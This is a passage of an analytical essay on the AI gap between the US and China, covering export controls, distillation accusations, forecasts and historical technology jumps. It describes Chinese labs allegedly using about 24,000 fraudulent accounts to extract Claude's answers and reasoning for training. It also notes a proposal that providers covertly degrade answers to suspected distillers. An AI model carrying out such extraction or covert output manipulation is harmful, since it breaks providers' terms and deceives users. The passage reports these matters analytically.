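With a tenth of the compute, the lag is about 15 months. If the leaders also triple their compute every year and the ratio stays the same, the frontier moves faster, and the lag shrinks to about ten months with a tenth of the compute and five with a third. These figures are rough because the estimate behind them is very uncertain. But most estimates of K3's lag, which ranged from just over one month to six, would not rule out that its developer had only a third of the leaders' compute. Controls could therefore be depriving Chinese companies of most of the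 compute they would otherwise have, even if the visible gap stayed at a few months.

#### The case that controls spurred efficiency

Sebastian Elbaum, another fellow quoted by Froman, argued that DeepSeek had to find savings because it lacked the best chips. Its engineers wrote low-level code to work around their hardware's limited bandwidth, which would not have been necessary with Nvidia's latest chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also carried the view that DeepSeek's efficiency was probably an indirect result of the controls. The economist Keyu Jin told Gordon that the restrictions had "mobilized the entire nation" to make better chips.

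It is reasonable to argue that the chip shortage made Chinese engineers more efficient, but DeepSeek V3's training cost was at best about half what the existing trend predicted. American companies were also cutting costs quickly, without any shortage of legal chips. DeepSeek published its methods too, so companies with more computing power could make the same savings. The shortage may well have made Chinese engineers more careful while still leaving them with weaker models than they would otherwise have built.

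Kat Duffy argued in the same collection that most countries want useful AI soon and at a low price, and that pressure on Chinese developers could make them the leading suppliers of it. A comparison of frontier models would miss this risk.

### Distillation

US officials and companies have argued since R1's release that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, cited "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The first detailed public figures came a year later.

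#### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, all in breach of the company's terms.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
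| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic said that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, which lets a student model learn the steps as well as the answer. It also said that it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

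Whether Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are a lot depends on the stage of training. If each produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, about one two-thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That could not replace pre-training, but it would be a lot for the early part of post-training, where a model learns from worked examples. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, puts such datasets at around a million prompts.

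#### The claims about K3

Kratsios also alleged on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on the 15th. Shen (2026) reported the exchange in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

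Xian's dates understated the gap between Fable 5 and K3. Fable 5 first came out in June, about five weeks before K3. The US government then had it withdrawn over security concerns, and it returned on 1 July. Five weeks is still too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, though a developer could add some of Fable's answers late in post-training. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably made no difference to K3. But Xian's reply did not address older Claude models, which Moonshot had been able to query for much longer.

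Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied the accusation. It did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment in July, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded".

On 27 July China's Ministry of Commerce complained that the American claims lacked evidence and a legal basis. It pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and accused Washington of a double standard, saying many US companies had distilled Chinese models. In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation. The public denial and private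 defence are compatible only if Chinese officials do not consider ordinary distillation theft.

#### The September advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation, which the agencies called the core of the companies' strategy. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

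The agencies also made the fair point that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded the cost of data acquired through distillation. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled includes Grok 4, which came out six months after R1, so part of the list can only apply to models DeepSeek released after R1.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. The advisory supports Anthropic's accusation but may not be independent evidence, since the agencies could have drawn on the American companies' own records.

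Reuters found more open evidence in over 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation of American models is clearly common in China, but it is much less clear how much it has contributed to narrowing the gap. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

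The experts quoted by Shen objected that a model's output is not copyrighted. That objection is relevant to whether Moonshot stole anything, but it doesn't help determine whether K3 would have been as good without Claude's answers.

#### Why copying matters for a forecast

A developer that depends on copying has to wait for something to copy, so its lag on the copied skills cannot be shorter than the time it needs to collect answers and train on them. It may stay a few months behind for years without ever taking the lead. It would also fall further behind if American companies found a way to cut off access, as Kratsios argued in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

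A developer with strong methods of its own does not face this limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought K3 proved that Chinese ability was real. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also said that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Lambert's technical explanation is that copied examples give a model a start in a new field, but reinforcement learning now produces a growing share of the final performance, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

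There is also an argument that copying works poorly on long tasks. A student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's examples soon reaches situations that are rare in them or missing altogether, as jianyuh (2026), in *On Policy Distillation*, explains. Suppose the student departs from anything the teacher demonstrated with a probability of 1% at each step. The chance that it is still on familiar ground after T steps is

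0.99ᵀ,

which is 82% after 20 steps and under 1% after 500. On a short exam question this hardly matters, but on a day-long programming job the student will almost certainly have to recover from situations that it never saw the teacher handle.

On-policy distillation is meant to solve this by having the teacher assess the student's own attempts, token by token. That normally requires the teacher's internal probabilities, which a closed model's developer rarely provides. jianyuh reports that even this method is brittle on long tasks, although the paper under discussion proposes a fix. A student can also learn to recover through reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The calculation therefore covers only pure copying, which is not all that a Chinese developer does.

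K3's results were mixed. It beat Fable 5 on SWE Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, although refusals had lowered Fable's score. It did far worse than American models on the British and American cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Claude's safety filters block hacking requests, so a dataset copied from Claude would contain little about hacking. The weak cybersecurity results fit the accusation of copying, but they could also mean that Moonshot put less effort into hacking skills.

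Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, given how specific Anthropic's claims are. The evidence that those answers account for most of K3's ability is weak, and it is even weaker for Fable 5's answers in particular.

### Underestimates and overestimates of China

In February 2024, 11 months before R1 appeared, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told reporters that China was at least a year behind in generative AI and might be falling further back. The investor Jenny Xiao put the gap at two to three years, according to The Straits Times. One reason for these estimates was that the Chinese start-up 01.AI had recently topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some of Meta's technology.

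"A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Gordon about China's ability to develop such breakthroughs. Ding thought Chinese companies had begun to close the gap in the autumn of 2024, with smaller models that they could train more efficiently. In early 2024 it was defensible to estimate that China lagged by about a year, but it was a mistake to expect the gap to keep growing.

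Some people then discounted R1's success. Thomas Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether DeepSeek might be a "Beijing-coordinated deepfake". He thought China's challenge had a shoddy foundation that good American policy could undermine. Dependence on American technology was a fair criticism, but it did not make the model any less capable.

In July 2026 the error was in the opposite direction. Axios announced that America's commanding lead was "gone", and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*, which put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Only the estimates based on the Artificial Analysis index came close to supporting that. Axios had compared CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind with K3's place in Arena's rankings, and concluded that the lead might have collapsed.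 Part of that apparent collapse came from changing the measure. The article also mentioned distillation, smuggled chips and forthcoming American models, including Claude Opus 5, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed this.

### Who gains from each account

American AI companies can use either account. If Chinese developers advance by copying, that strengthens the case for sanctions on cheaper competitors and for the chip controls that Anthropic has long supported. It also reassures investors, which mattered in July because Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). If China has caught up, American companies have a better argument against strict safety rules at home. Ball's praise for K3 seems to go against OpenAI's interest, but it also adds urgency to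 his warning, reported by Scientific American, that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

Nvidia gains if officials decide that controls are pointless, and Huang often argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, Huang defended American companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia also had an interest in disputing the claim that its banned chips had reached Moonshot. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

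Advocates of open models, such as Lambert, benefit if K3's abilities are Moonshot's own, because the accusation of copying threatens their supply of cheap, modifiable models. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese models. Moonshot has a financial stake as well. Singh reported in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that the company was preparing to list in Hong Kong and reportedly seeking a valuation of about $50 billion.

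Beijing wants Chinese AI to look like proof of self-reliance, so it has little reason to discuss American chips or American training data. Washington can blame the narrowing gap on theft rather than on its own policy. Kratsios's claim about the servers in Thailand was less convenient for Washington, because it implied that US controls had failed to keep banned chips from Moonshot. That makes it slightly more credible than the distillation claim, although he published no evidence for either.

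A source's interest in a claim is a reason to ask for evidence rather than to assume the claim is false. Anthropic has as much to gain as anyone from the claim that the success came from copying, but it also gave the most checkable details.

### What governments did

The first restrictions on DeepSeek were based on concerns about data and security, not on how capable R1 was. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the app at the end of January 2025. Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices within about two weeks of R1's release, and South Korea suspended new downloads in February.

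American trade policy was less consistent. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added 80 organisations to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to buy American technology. DeepSeek was not among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. In April the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, but it later scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have limited AI training abroad.

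A US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the blacklist in 2025. By June 2026 the administration had still not added it, or more than 100 other companies, because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The Commerce Department had posted no additions since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. DeepSeek's absence from the list therefore did not mean that officials thought it harmless.

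After K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning and blacklisting Moonshot, and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. The Commerce Department began investigating how Chinese companies were getting restricted chips. In November developers at a leading Chinese laboratory were still worried about a ban on their open-weight models, so the threat had not yet become policy. In the September advisory, the three agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil a rival's training data, but legitimate customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

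The firmest step was a rule on chips in other countries, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. It requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences for the most advanced chips. The rule came out as Trump left for a meeting with Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that Trump often makes such threats before meeting Chinese leaders. The rule's timing is therefore weak evidence that officials had learned anything new about Chinese models.

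Forecasters can use the rule as a test. If rented chips supply about a quarter of China's AI computing and the department enforces the rule, Chinese companies should find large training runs harder to arrange in 2027, and their lag should grow some months later. If the lag keeps shrinking, either enforcement failed or the chips mattered less than US officials thought.

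## Expert statements and formal forecasts, compared with what followed

Researchers, executives and investors judged R1 and K3 within days, while governments took months to decide what to do about them. Enough time has passed to check most of these early claims about R1.

### What people said about R1

Some of the best-known remarks cannot be checked against what followed. Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" remark did not predict a particular outcome. Platformer's column *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek*, published on the day of the crash, called the company "a kind of Rorschach test". AI sceptics saw proof that Silicon Valley was wasting money, people who wanted America to move faster saw a reason to hurry, and safety researchers saw the arms race they had feared.

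Claims about export controls were almost as hard to check. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told TIME that China would have achieved even more with more chips. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe.

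Other people made statements that later events could contradict. TIME interviewed Lennart Heim and Oliver Stephenson. Platformer quoted Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Axios journalist Dan Primack. OpenAI head Sam Altman posted about R1 on X on 27 January and answered questions on Reddit four days later.

| Who | Claim in January 2025 | Record to December 2026 |
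|---|---|---|
| Heim | R1 was no leap in frontier capabilities | Right. On Epoch's index, Chinese models were over seven months behind by December 2025. |
| Amodei | V3's low cost was an expected point on a falling curve | Roughly right, to within a factor of about two |
| Amodei | Several companies could make good reasoning models, but only temporarily | Right for 2025, wrong for 2026 |
| Altman | OpenAI would release much better models, but with a smaller lead than before | Right on both, though he underestimated how much of the lead would go |
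| Stephenson | Demand for Nvidia's chips would not fall | Right. Quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026. |
| Mollick | A 95% price cut in reasoning models would not break the leading companies | Right. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public by mid-2026. |
| Primack | R1 could be an "extinction-level event" for venture funds that had overinvested in model developers | Has not happened |
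| Clark | The spread of AI was now "guaranteed" | Right for models a few months behind the frontier |

The specialists did well on the whole, and best where they stuck to engineering and cost. Amodei put a limit on his second claim. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he described a "crossover point" that would "rapidly cease" as everyone spent more on reasoning training. His prediction held for the rest of 2025. But when Nathan Lambert ranked developers by their best model in Interconnects in July 2026, he placed Moonshot third, Zhipu fifth and Alibaba eighth, with Google's DeepMind seventh. Greater spending had not reduced the number of serious competitors as Amodei expected. Lambert also ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, whereas Altman had predicted only that OpenAI's lead would shrink.

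TIME itself wrote that the next generation of models would probably need ten or a hundred times as many chips as GPT-4, which looks too high. By the estimates given earlier for GPT-4 and V3, GPT-4 took roughly 2 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, or at most three to five times as many as GPT-4. The largest models may have needed far more.

TIME also expected export controls to limit how widely Chinese companies could deploy their models. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions fits that forecast, but the controls restricted the developers' own services much more than the use of their models, which other companies could run from the published weights.

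Whether R1 contained anything scientifically new is still in dispute. Demis Hassabis said in Paris in February 2025 that it was impressive work but not a new scientific advance. In a comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum copy of Amodei's essay, one reader pointed to R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples from people. The reader quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI tests, who thought R1-Zero more important than R1, and asked whether the big laboratories had already known the method or Amodei was playing it down. Outsiders cannot tell, because the closed laboratories had not published their methods. Hassabis's better-known phrase, "massive overreaction", dates from January 2026, when Nvidia's recovery was already public knowledge, so it should not count as a forecast.

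### Why estimates of K3's lag ranged from two weeks to eight months

The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported that Ryan Fedasiuk put the gap after K3 at a couple of weeks, compared with the earlier conventional wisdom of six to eight months. In the same month, Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put it at about eight months.

| Who | Estimated lag | What they compared |
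|---|---|---|
| Ryan Fedasiuk | A couple of weeks | K3 and the latest released American models |
| Nathan Lambert | 3–5 months | Rankings of released models |
| Dean Ball | About 3.5–6.5 months | Own use of K3 for programming |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | At least 4, median 6 months | Expected practical performance |
| Ryan Greenblatt | About 8 months | Quality of pre-training |

Ball wrote that K3 seemed about on par with the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. He did not give a number, so the range in the table is the time from that quarter to K3's release.

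Fedasiuk's figure of a two-week lag is hard to reconcile with the release dates. It would require K3 to be better than Fable 5, which was already five weeks old, but Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Fable 5.

Greenblatt's figure estimates K3's lag in pre-training. He judged this from K3's "forward pass" mathematics, meaning problems that a model answers at once without writing out any steps, which excludes much of what later training adds. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Greenblatt found K3 to be about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Those models came out in May and November 2025, and the midpoint is almost eleven months before K3. Greenblatt shortened the lag to eight months because K3 had other advantages.

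Mowshowitz thought that K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training, partly because of distillation. If so, the estimates that K3 was eight months behind the frontier in pre-training and six months behind as a finished product are compatible. The six-month estimate matters to a customer choosing a model, while the eight-month estimate is more useful for guessing how much room Moonshot has to improve and how much of K3's strength it could reproduce without American models to learn from.

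Counting unreleased models adds another few months to the gap. That spring, the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argued that the gap was under two months, because K2.6 came out in April and scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for February's Opus 4.6. A reply objected that Anthropic had already been using Mythos internally in February, and estimated the true gap at about six months. Both could be right about K2.6. Index-based calculations for K3 in scaling01 show the same effect, with a backward-looking lag of one to six months and a forward-looking lag of about nine to eleven.

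The estimates differed mostly because people were answering different questions. Lambert, Ball and Mowshowitz all judged K3 as a product, and their ranges overlap between four and five months.

Later measurements favour the shorter of these estimates. Sebastian Raschka's figure of 95 days, counted from the release of the weights, becomes 84 days, or just under three months, when counted from K3's launch. Mozilla's September estimate of 4.4 months for open-weight models falls inside Lambert's range. Nothing published since supports an estimate of a couple of weeks. Greenblatt's estimate is untested, because these indices score finished products.

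### Forecasts that people wrote down in advance

A dated prediction is better evidence of foresight than a comment made after a release, which can draw on what everyone already knows. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. In October 2024 it predicted that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 did so three months later by small margins, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, 97.3% to 96.4% on the MATH-500 test and 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

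In October 2025 the same report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. Mowshowitz, in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), published his own probability beside those of a prediction market, Manifold, and two AI models. Forecasters often score such probabilities with the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

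State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction as a hit because K3 reached first place on Arena's web development board, but noted that this was one task board and not overall supremacy. An earlier essay from the same team, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, had set a stricter standard. It stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and required first place on a broad leaderboard, which K3 never reached. Which standard is used reverses the forecasters' ranking.

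| Forecaster | Probability in October 2025 | Brier score if K3 counts | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 74% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mowshowitz | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Manifold | 34% | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Mowshowitz had said he would be "very surprised" by a Chinese first place on the Artificial Analysis index and less surprised by one on Arena, which he considered easier to manipulate. K3's later results fit his expectations well, although his 40% forecast gets a mediocre score under the official grading.

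Other forecasts about Chinese and open-weight models had mixed results.

- Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated in May 2025 that China was three to six months behind and unlikely to overtake the United States for long. No Chinese lead has followed, but the lag on Epoch's index was longer than six months by that December.
- In November 2025 Lambert expected that companies such as Z.ai might join the leading Chinese developers the next year, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index until K3.
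- Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), which Lambert wrote before K3, predicted that closed American laboratories would clearly draw ahead and that Chinese ones would run into funding trouble, perhaps by the end of the year. Then K3 narrowed the gap and Moonshot began planning a stock-market listing. Lambert expected any funding trouble to show in the models three to nine months later, so part of this bet remains open.
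- Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors global risks, estimated in April 2026 that an open model at the level of Mythos would arrive around 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A later forecast gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. Both are open.

Lambert's case is the most instructive because he knows the Chinese laboratories well and had visited several. In the same article he called them technically very strong and correctly said that their models were keeping up on established benchmarks. He also expected a lack of money to slow them down, which has not happened, at least at Moonshot.

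Some disagreements last because people score forecasts against different records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", at 2.7% in March 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. The percentage appears to come from Arena's ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. If the ratings are around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the percentage by two-fifths without changing any votes. "Effectively closed" is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a forecaster was right.

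### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

Large surveys keep one prominent expert from dominating the forecast. The longest-running series on AI comes from Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research project AI Impacts, who asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. In the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, the date was 2060, only one year earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The next survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents, and the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 forecast.

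ChatGPT was probably not the only cause, since GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys and the second one drew on more conferences. But OpenAI had been selling developers access to closely related models for months before ChatGPT, so specialists could have seen much of what they later reacted to. Like investors after R1, many seem to have changed their minds when a product became famous.

The 2023 answers also depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave 2116 as the date when machines could take over every *occupation*, 69 years later than their date for every *task*. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A shift of 13 years is large, but smaller than the effect of rewording the question.

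### Experts against trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, to make forecasts. The first accuracy results, published in September 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of about 10%, and AI specialists about 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the typical superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the typical AI specialist in 2030.

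The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), runs roughly monthly surveys over three years. It began with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts have different kinds of knowledge. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 who answered that survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

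The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had to correct one LEAP result soon after publishing it. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed this out, FRI revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

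The eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes for nine months of very fast progress, and the public's average hardly moved.

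The same wave included a question whose forecasts could be checked unusually soon. It concerned METR's task lengths, here at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, whereas scaling01 estimated that task lengths at a 50% success rate had recently been doubling about every four months.

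Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on this benchmark. Their median date for reliable eight-hour tasks is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found in the fourth wave that the two groups are close on most questions, so combining their forecasts would not have removed the error they shared.

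Forecasters in the second wave, in the late summer of 2025, gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If the chance were the same every year, that would imply about 6% in the first year. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). This miss alone could be bad luck, but together with the METR result and the 2022 tournament, it seems to reflect a tendency to expect AI to improve too slowly.

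None of these panels covered R1 or K3 directly. They are evidence of how well experts forecast capability, which ought to be easier than judging significance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth wave, covers forecasts of harm from AI as far ahead as 2050, and nobody will be able to score most of them soon.

### Being right about the technology and wrong about its significance

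The *State of AI Report*'s record shows a similar difference between subjects. By 2025 it had graded 59 of its own predictions, with a success rate of 75% on industry, 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics. The exact figures mean little, because each group was small and the report chooses bold predictions. But the order is plausible. A research prediction is mostly about what engineers can do next, while a geopolitical one also depends on how governments, companies and voters respond.

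In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that expert intuition is reliable only in regular environments where people get enough feedback to learn. An engineer who guesses how a model will behave can run it and find out that afternoon. Someone who guesses how a release will affect the balance between two countries waits a year or more for an unclear answer. R1 and K3 came 18 months apart, so even a careful commentator has had very few chances to learn from mistakes. Most year-ahead predictions about AI are also never checked, according to the State of AI Report (2026).

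Experts also have a stake in what people conclude. In July 2026 Lambert wrote that many of the people shaping the discussion had clear incentives to play down the best open models. Mowshowitz wrote the same week that many others badly wanted a second DeepSeek moment, to promote open models or to argue against regulation. Such motives probably distort claims about significance more than technical claims, because people can soon catch a false benchmark claim.

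Some of the commentary was also rushed. Mowshowitz published his six-month estimate when few people had been able to use K3, and warned that his margin of error was wider than usual. Some testers were still waiting for a first reply from Moonshot's overloaded servers. After Ball's remarks on K3 drew a wave of hostility, he said he could no longer do the quick public analysis he used to do, because the replies had stopped being useful feedback. If careful people withdraw, a larger share of the first week's comments will come from less careful people.

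#### Were specialists less surprised?

People who had followed DeepSeek since 2024 have a good reply to all this. They knew about its V2 price war and the R1-lite preview, and Platformer wrote that "everyone basically already assumed" open developers would copy the leaders while costs fell. The October 2024 prediction is dated evidence for their view. Mollick similarly thought K3 was roughly where he would have expected it on the curve, and its estimated score on Epoch's index is consistent with that.

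The reply holds for the model but much less for its consequences. People could know that a good open reasoning model was coming without being able to predict that Nvidia would lose $589 billion in market value in a day, or that Baidu and Moonshot would start publishing their weights. Heim was right that R1 was not a leap at the frontier, but its largest lasting effects may have come from being free to download. Some people who knew the field were also unprepared, as Jeffrey Ding admitted about his own view of China. People tend to remember being less surprised than they were, so a dated forecast is much better evidence than a later claim to have expected the event.

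## How often earlier surprises marked a lasting change

To estimate the probability that a surprise release marks a lasting change, the obvious starting point is how often earlier surprises did. R1 and K3 are not enough to estimate that rate, because they are only two cases and people picked them for being dramatic. Better sources are a study of sudden jumps in the history of technology and the record of other AI releases that briefly looked like a new R1.

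### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, the project behind the long-running surveys of AI researchers, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in past technologies, to help judge how likely one is in AI. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty and image searches for steep graphs. Where they could find data, they chose a measure of progress, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected its historical records. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

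They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the previous value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the jump is 95 years. Because the five years are subtracted, a long pause followed by catching up does not count as a jump.

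The counts below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with its last major update in 2020). AI Impacts classed jumps of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

| | All jumps | Robust jumps |
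|---|---|---|
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The events include the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculated that on average 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust jumps, or 4.9% in trends that had at least one.

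These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound". The rates also depend on which curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a trend of steady growth in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a trend that allows for accelerating growth.

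The *Great Eastern* also shows that a large jump need not change much. Its owners never filled its holds, it lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. In contrast, progress sped up after a jump in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1987 a new one worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a real jump is a good reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

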